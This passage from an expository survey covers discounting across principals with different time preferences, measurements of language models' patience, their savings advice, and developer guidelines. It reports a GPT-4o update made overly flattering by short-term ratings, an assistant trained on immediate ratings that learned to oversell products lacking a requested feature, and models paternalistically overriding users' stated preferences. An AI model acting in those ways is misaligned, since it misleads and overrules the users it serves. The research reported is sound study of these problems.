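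The drawback is that the patient party's preferences gradually come to dominate. The weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at each step, so it is about 357 times as large after ten steps. Play would then have to bring a reward of more than 107, instead of the usual 0.5, to be chosen over work. For the couple with rates of 1% and 10%, the change is slower, but after thirty years the woman would count about 15 times as much as the man.

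The man might have agreed to this at the start, when he hardly cared about year thirty. But when year thirty comes, he cares about it as much as he once cared about year one, and the assistant gives his wishes little weight. Pitis sees this as a serious objection, because a fully consistent group lets its preferences on the first day decide everything that follows, and he thinks people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

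Millner and Heal (2016) had already derived the same weights in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, a reply to Jackson and Yariv. They point out that the earlier theorem assumes the group ranks future plans the same way at every date. A group can be consistent without this assumption if its weights change with time. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, obtain a consistent group by adapting the unanimity condition to allow for altruism.

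Millner and Heal also question the experimental evidence that groups choose inconsistently over time. Jackson and Yariv had people choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. But the planners made each choice only once and never had to reconsider a plan after part of it had been carried out, so the experiment could not show whether they would have kept to their plans.

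#### Waiting two years to renovate

In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) illustrate a plan with changing weights using a hotel that earns its two owners, Alice and Bob, 3 million dollars a year each. In the year they renovate it, each would lose 1 million instead, and after that each would earn 6 million a year. Alice's yearly discount factor γ is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Renovating at once is worth 11 million to her and 2 million to him, while never renovating is worth 9 million to her and 4.5 million to him. The sum of their values is highest, at 14.1 million, if they wait two years and then renovate.

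Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always maximise a sum of its principals' discounted rewards with a policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. After some point, the policy does whatever the most patient principal wants, and the others' preferences only break ties. A computer can find this policy efficiently unless two discount factors are almost equal, because the switch to the more patient principal's preferences can then take a very long time. In one of their examples, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the switch may take 762 steps.

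An agent that can't count steps does worse. If Alice and Bob renovated with a probability of 1/4 each year, whatever had happened before, the expected sum would be only 13.7 million. Finding the best policy that ignores the past is also computationally hard in general. Some methods still consider only such policies. For example, *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on agents with several goals, does so even though it allows each goal its own discount factor. In the work-and-play example, the best such policy is to work all the time, which yields a total of 3.00 instead of 3.20.

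### Letting old preferences fade

As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually forgets the weights it has built up. At each step, a party's new weight is

η × (old weight × γ of the party / γ of the group) + (1 − η) × starting weight

where η is a number from 0 to 1. If η is 1, the agent sticks to its first plan for good. If η is 0, it returns to the starting weights at every step, which is what caused the endless play. In between, the first plan has most of the influence early on and loses it over time.

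He tests this on an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten steps, it gradually stops valuing constant play and comes to value occasional play, which brings a reward only if it has not played recently. The last column gives the value of each plan by the agent's preferences at the first step:

| η | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
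| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the agent loses almost nothing as judged by its original preferences, and it eventually adapts. But it works for fifty steps without a break, even though its preferences have fully changed after ten. With a lower η, the agent adapts sooner but sacrifices more of the original plan. The table shows this trade-off but not which η is right, and people of different ages would probably choose different values.

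A simpler version resets the weights to their starting values every N steps. In the original example, the agent would then play once at the start of each N-step period and work for the rest.

#### The group's own discount factor

The theorem does not determine the group's discount factor in the formula. Pitis mentions several ways to set it, such as using the highest individual factor or making the weights add up to 1 at each step. He calls the choice a normative question and leaves it open.

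When η is 1, the group's factor γ doesn't affect what the agent does, because it changes every party's weight by the same proportion. With historical discounting, the designer's choice of γ can determine whether the work ever gets done. Suppose η is 0.5 in the original work-and-play example. If γ is 0.9, the weight of play never falls below 0.69, so playing is always worth at least 0.34, compared with 0.3 for working, and the agent plays forever. If γ is 0.5, the weight of work grows, and the agent plays twice and then works forever.

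Someone must also choose the starting weights. Adding up discounted rewards favours patient people from the start, because one unit of reward per step forever is worth 10 to someone with a γ of 0.9 and 2 to someone with a γ of 0.5. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, propose scaling each person's values so that the worst option counts as 0 and the best as 1. In the work-and-play example, this cuts the weight of work to a third of the weight of play, and the best plan becomes playing three times before starting work. But the result depends on which options set the scale. If a far more rewarding kind of work became available, the existing work would count for less, even though nobody valued it differently.

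### A common rate, a bargain or separate budgets

Using **one rate for everybody** would remove the inconsistency, and Pitis asks whether there might be an objective time preference to use. If pure time preference is a mistake, as Sidgwick and Rawls thought, the common rate should leave it out. Without such an ethical argument, any common rate is arbitrary, and a rate in the middle need not lead to a compromise. An assistant that used the average of Alice's and Bob's discount factors, 1/2, would never renovate, which is what Bob wants. It would renovate at once, as Alice wants, with any factor above 4/7.

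People may also have good reasons to discount differently. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he can. A shared discount rate based on his life expectancy would leave her short of money in old age.

A designer could at least show people what each discount rate would lead to. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends training policies for a range of discount factors and letting the user choose among the results. Alice and Bob would probably find renovation dates easier to discuss than discount factors, but they would still have to agree on a date.

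They could **bargain**, but the outcome depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the hotel then stays as it is, Bob already has his favourite option and can refuse every proposal. If Alice can then go ahead without him, she has no reason to wait two years. Peitler and Schlag add that the two best-known bargaining solutions, Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, can't be described as picking the favourite option of a group with coherent preferences over gambles, so a group that uses either one fails the first of Pitis's conditions.

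Bargaining works better if they can also trade earlier money for later money. Suppose they renovate at once and Alice pays both shares of the cost. Bob receives the hotel's entire income of 12 million in the following year and half of it in the year after that, after which Alice receives all of it. This deal is worth 11.3 million to her and 4.7 million to him, more than either could get from any renovation date with equal shares. Bahmani and colleagues mention a similar result for repeated games, where patient players can support impatient ones early in return for cooperation.

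The deal leaves Bob with no income from the fourth year on, so it will last only if he can't reopen it. An assistant that reset the owners to equal weight each year would start sending him half the income again. Alice would have foreseen this and never agreed to pay his share.

**Separate budgets** could let an assistant serve each person by their own γ, without averaging. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. A planner gives them half each. Ada spends most of hers in ten years while Bertha saves. If the planner then returns and again gives them equal weight, without regard to the past, she will take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share of the enjoyment. Their example supports weights that take account of history, but it also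 supports dividing the money once and letting each sister spend it at her own rate.

This works well for pocket money or pensions, but not for decisions people must share, such as how warm to keep a living room or when to renovate a hotel lobby. It also leaves out people who are not there to claim a budget. In another example from Millner and Heal, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and in each period living citizens vote on how much to extract. Some care about their descendants and some do not. Each generation is likely to weigh these opinions again, regardless of what the previous one planned, and people born later can't recover oil that is already gone.

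## The time preferences of language models and assistants in use

A 35-year-old woman asks a chatbot how much of her pay to save. The chatbot has no measure of her patience and no discount rate for her old age, but any figure it recommends gives her life at 70 some weight against her life this year. Around half of American and British adults report using language models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026).

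The γ used to train the model does not supply this weight. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience. For a language model, each step is a short piece of text or a whole reply. Suppose γ is 0.999 per piece and a rating arrives at the end of a 500-piece reply. At the first piece, the rating has about 61% of its full weight, whether the model advises the woman to save a fifth of her pay or to spend all of it, because the years between 35 and 70 are not steps in the training. A higher γ would make the model take more account of how its reply ends, but would not make its advice more patient.

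A user's future can affect a language model's advice through what the model learned from text, the ratings people gave its answers, and the rules its developer wrote.

### Text and ratings

A language model first learns to predict text, which includes encouragement to live for today and a lot of advice to save. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), Goli and Singh found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people. Both models were more patient when questioned in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often don't mark the future tense. Other researchers had linked this feature of a language to the patience of its speakers. The models' patience therefore probably reflects patterns in their training text. Grammar may not be the cause, because people who write in different languages also differ in wealth, institutions and saving habits.

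In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to several generations and sizes of model. On six questions about time and risk preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On ten questions about evidence and probability, larger models instead came closer to the correct answers. Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models' preferences look more human partly because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. They did not test this, and size and training changed together in these models.

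### What the models choose

If a model had a stable discount function, researchers could measure it with the same choices between sooner and later money they offer people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. Across models, the hyperbola's fit improved with model size.

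Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of a discount curve does not determine how much weight it gives the future. Under a hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per month, a reward five years away keeps less than 2% of its value, while under an exponential rate of 1% a month it keeps about 55%. The study's main analysis also excluded models without consistent curves, so the result can't show how common stable discounting is.

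In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later. They estimated a hyperbolic discount rate (k) of 0.0016 per day for versions of Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, and 0.0025 for the smaller Qwen3-4B, compared with about 0.013 for the human comparison group. At these rates, 100 dollars in a month is worth about 95 dollars today to Claude and about 72 dollars to those people.

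The apparent patience of the Qwen models depended on the method. Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later payment until a model changed its answer, instead of using the questionnaire's fixed sums. With this method, Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, which made it look less patient than people, although it had looked five times as patient as people on the questionnaire.

The model was less willing to wait when asked to reason before answering. It often refused to wait even when the later sum was twenty times the earlier one. In one case, it took 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week. When the later sum was 85 dollars, it had mentioned possible inflation, though ordinary inflation could not matter over seven days. Sometimes its answer contradicted its reasoning, as when it argued for taking 14 dollars today but then chose to wait for 280.

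By contrast, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models comply better with standard axioms of rational choice when they reason first. The two results are compatible, because a model can rank gambles more coherently after reasoning and still misapply a financial cliché. The erratic answers also come from small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger models that people mostly use for advice may be more consistent.

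A model's choices about hypothetical money may also be a poor guide to how it acts. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025), models decided whether to accept job offers or keep searching. The researchers could infer an effective discount factor from these decisions, but some sets of decisions fitted no consistent preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers to 15 preference tests with their play in three games about shared resources. The tests did not consistently predict the play, although a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

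Those tests measured concern for other players and for the environment, so the mismatch is only indirect evidence about patience. But Abels and colleagues estimated both a discount factor and the chance that a model looks only one step ahead. Without the second estimate, a system that fails to work out later consequences would be mistaken for one that gives them no weight, a problem that also affects studies of discounting.

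### Deadlines and the order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer did not depend on patience. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Most questions set a deadline for the result. With a two-year deadline, only the smaller sum arrives in time.

Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly almost every time when the deadline was one to five years away. A version of Qwen3-4B chose the sum that would arrive too late about half the time, because at these deadlines it nearly always took whichever option came first in the question. Swapping the two options changed its answer in at least 94% of cases.

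The Claude models' choices jumped from the smaller sum to the larger one at a deadline of ten years, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this success as a simple cutoff rule. But a model that reasoned perfectly about the deadline would make the same jump, because the larger sum arrives in ten years. The results at 20 and 50 years are better evidence of a shortcut, because both sums arrive before those deadlines and the smaller Claude models began to choose according to the order of the options.

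The order of the options again affected the models' choices when the question gave no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum every time if it came second, but only 23% of the time if it came first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 94% and 17%. Averaging the two orders would make either model look moderately patient, when it was mostly choosing the second option. Claude Opus 4.7 was much more consistent and chose the later sum at least 92% of the time in both orders.

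GPT-5.4 also responded to the amount, waiting for 100,000 dollars in 62.5% of cases and for 300,000 or 500,000 dollars every time. If an extra dollar is worth the same at any amount, 20,000 dollars in six months and 100,000 in ten years are equal at a discount rate of about 18% a year, so GPT-5.4 behaved roughly like someone with a somewhat lower rate. Such a rate is well above zero and within the range of many estimates for people.

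### Personas and stated time orientation

An assistant without a stable discount rate of its own could still serve people well if it adopted theirs when they described it. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this with 12 models. Each model was given eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 over the eight questions. It had to name the first question at which it preferred the later payment. Some runs began with an instruction to be future-oriented, and others with an instruction to be present-oriented.

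The measure of success was the difference between the discount factors in the two conditions, which could be at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o became less patient when it was supposed to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, so the instruction had no effect. Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied widely even when the question stayed the same.

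The scale is too coarse to show whether a model follows a person's discount rate. A model that waits three extra weeks for one more cent is at the patient end of the scale, and anyone with a yearly rate below about 140% should wait that long. A saver who discounts at 3% and a borrower who discounts at 100% would give identical answers. The test shows whether a model understands the instruction at all, and ten of the twelve showed little sign of understanding it. Most of these models are old for late 2026, so the failures may not carry over to current assistants.

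Personas changed the models' patience unevenly. In the tests by Mazyaki and colleagues, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini became more patient as a finance minister and less patient in a disaster, but no model's patience changed reliably between Iran, Europe and the United States. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer the questionnaire as a heroin user, the discount rate k was about 1.6 times as high, while for real patients it is roughly twice as high. With reasoning switched on, though, the larger Qwen model chose to wait in 22 of the 27 questions. Its stated reason was that waiting would help with recovery, and it once chose to receive 54 dollars after 117 days over the same amount immediately.

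An assistant that learns about its user from a description may correct the user's time preferences when its instructions were to copy them. If a man mentions that he is in debt and struggling with an addiction, the model may answer according to how such a man ought to choose rather than how he would choose, even though nobody decided that it should.

Developers may eventually be able to change a model's patience by altering how it computes its answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal calculations of Qwen3-4B and multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, although adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen found that using such changes to push models towards taking risks lowered the discount rate implied by the models' choices, while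 pushing them towards caution raised it. In people, by contrast, greater aversion to risk tends to go with greater patience. A developer who made a financial assistant more cautious in this way might also make it more impatient without noticing.

### What the models advise

A model's advice matters more to the woman of 35 than its choices about imaginary payments to itself. To study such advice, Choukhmane and colleagues had about 1,000 American adults write the messages they would send to a language model when asking about spending, saving and investing. A second language model turned the written advice into amounts. The researchers then simulated lives in which people followed the advice every year, with realistic wages, unemployment and investment returns.

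To summarise the results, they asked how patient an ideal planner would have to be to accumulate similar savings. They estimated the planner's discount factor and aversion to risk together. The factors, with the yearly rates they imply, were:

| Model | Who wrote the request | γ per year | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Survey respondents | 1.034 | −3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Survey respondents | 1.054 | −5.1% |
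| GPT-5.6 Terra | Survey respondents | 1.032 | −3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | The researchers | 0.990 | 1.0% |

A factor above 1 means that a later benefit counts for more than an earlier one. At a factor of 1.034, a benefit thirty years away would have 2.7 times the weight of an equal benefit today, and at 0.990 it would have 0.74 times the weight. The researchers replaced what the respondents had written with a request that stated all the person's circumstances and asked for professional advice in the person's interest. This change altered the implied weight of old age by a factor of more than three.

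GPT-5.2 probably does not value the future more than the present. Almost a third of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of a person's assets, a popular rule of thumb among American advisers. When a simulated person lost his job and about half his income, the model advised him to cut his spending by about half too, even if he had plenty of savings. A patient planner would have used the savings, which are largely meant for such times. Familiar rules of thumb explain these details better than a preference for later years does, and the model could easily have learned those rules from its training text.

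Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that the advice may set high targets because people usually fall short of them. That would be mildly paternalistic, and anyone who followed the advice exactly would save too much. The advice does differ from how the respondents behave. More than 20% of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while almost everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30. But low pay can keep savings small as easily as impatience can. The model made some allowance for this by recommending a savings rate about ten percentage points lower when a request mentioned financial hardship.

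These figures also show that a model's choices for itself may be a poor guide to its advice. GPT-5.4 sometimes chose 20,000 dollars soon over 100,000 dollars in ten years, while the advice from the models released before and after it implied a discount rate below zero. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer who checked only the models' choices for themselves would expect their advice to favour more spending and less saving than it does.

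### Ratings that come before the consequences

People usually rate an answer within seconds of reading it, when they can judge its tone but not its results. Relying too heavily on such ratings is the same error as judging a video site by viewing time alone. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not properly allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In May it added that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This is OpenAI's own account of a mistake with several causes, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

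In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulation of what happens to someone who follows an AI's answer before they judge it. In one setting, a customer asks an AI shop assistant for a product with a particular feature. Under ordinary training, immediate ratings rose while the customers' real benefit fell, because the assistant learned to make products that lacked the feature sound better than they were. When raters first saw how the purchase turned out, training produced more truthful advice and better outcomes. They argue that this can work even if the AI supplies the simulation, because raters no longer have to rely on a prediction that the answer has distorted.

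The method mainly corrects the rater's information, but it may also change whose time preferences the AI learns. For the woman with the colleague's task, for example, the work is worth −4 now and the later benefit of 6 counts for half. If an assistant accepts the task for her and she rates the decision at once, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1 to her. If she rates it when the benefit arrives, the benefit counts in full, so the decision is worth −4 + 6 = +2, even if she still gives the past work its full weight. The assistant learns to decline such tasks from the first rating and to accept them from the second, although she knew all the facts both times.

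Whether the later rating is better depends on which of a person's viewpoints should count, which is disputed. Caplin and Leahy would give the later viewpoint some weight. Sugden would object if the assistant used it to overrule a decision that was the person's to make. The dispute doesn't arise for the customer who was misled about a product, because she would have chosen differently at the time if she had known the truth.

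Raters can also trust simulated outcomes more easily for a purchase than for a pension, where they would have to believe a simulation of events thirty years away. Real outcomes would avoid that problem, but raters would have to wait for them, and using them could restore the incentive for long schemes that Farquhar and colleagues found in their loan experiment. Simulation avoids part of this danger because the AI's real later actions do not affect the rating.

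### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should treat users, and use these documents in training. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider a user's immediate request, the goal behind it and the user's long-term wellbeing. Anthropic warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage a dependence that they would not endorse on reflection. It also tells Claude to avoid paternalism. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice.

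In the versions of its Model Spec published in 2025, OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader aims, and fulfilling it would probably be a serious mistake, the assistant should briefly say so and then do as the user asks, unless another rule forbids it. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider the long term when it gives advice, but to leave the final decision to the user.

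OpenAI's position is roughly that an assistant may object to a user's choice but should then carry it out. Anthropic also leaves most decisions to the user, but gives more weight to what he would endorse on reflection, which can differ from what he asks for. Suppose a user asks at noon to be kept off a video site, then asks at eleven that night to be let back on. Under OpenAI's rules, a user's later instruction generally replaces his earlier one, so the assistant should let him in, perhaps with a reminder. Anthropic's text gives Claude a reason to take the noon request more seriously, but also a reason to respect the choice he makes at eleven, and it doesn't specify exactly how to weigh them.

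An app could settle this in advance. Both companies let businesses set rules, within limits, for the models they build on, and in OpenAI's system the developer's instructions outrank the user's. If the man agreed at noon to a block with a 20-minute delay, the app could store the block as its own rule, and his request at eleven would not cancel it.

Neither document gives a discount rate or a method for finding one. Their guidance is most useful when a user has stated a wish that seems to conflict with his interests, because the assistant can then raise the conflict and let him decide. The woman who asks how much to save has not stated any wish about timing. If the assistant gives her a figure straight away, the figure will depend on whatever time preferences it picked up from its training text and ratings. The assistant could first ask how she would feel about having less to spend at 40 to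 have more at 70, and show her how much she could spend at both ages under each saving rate.
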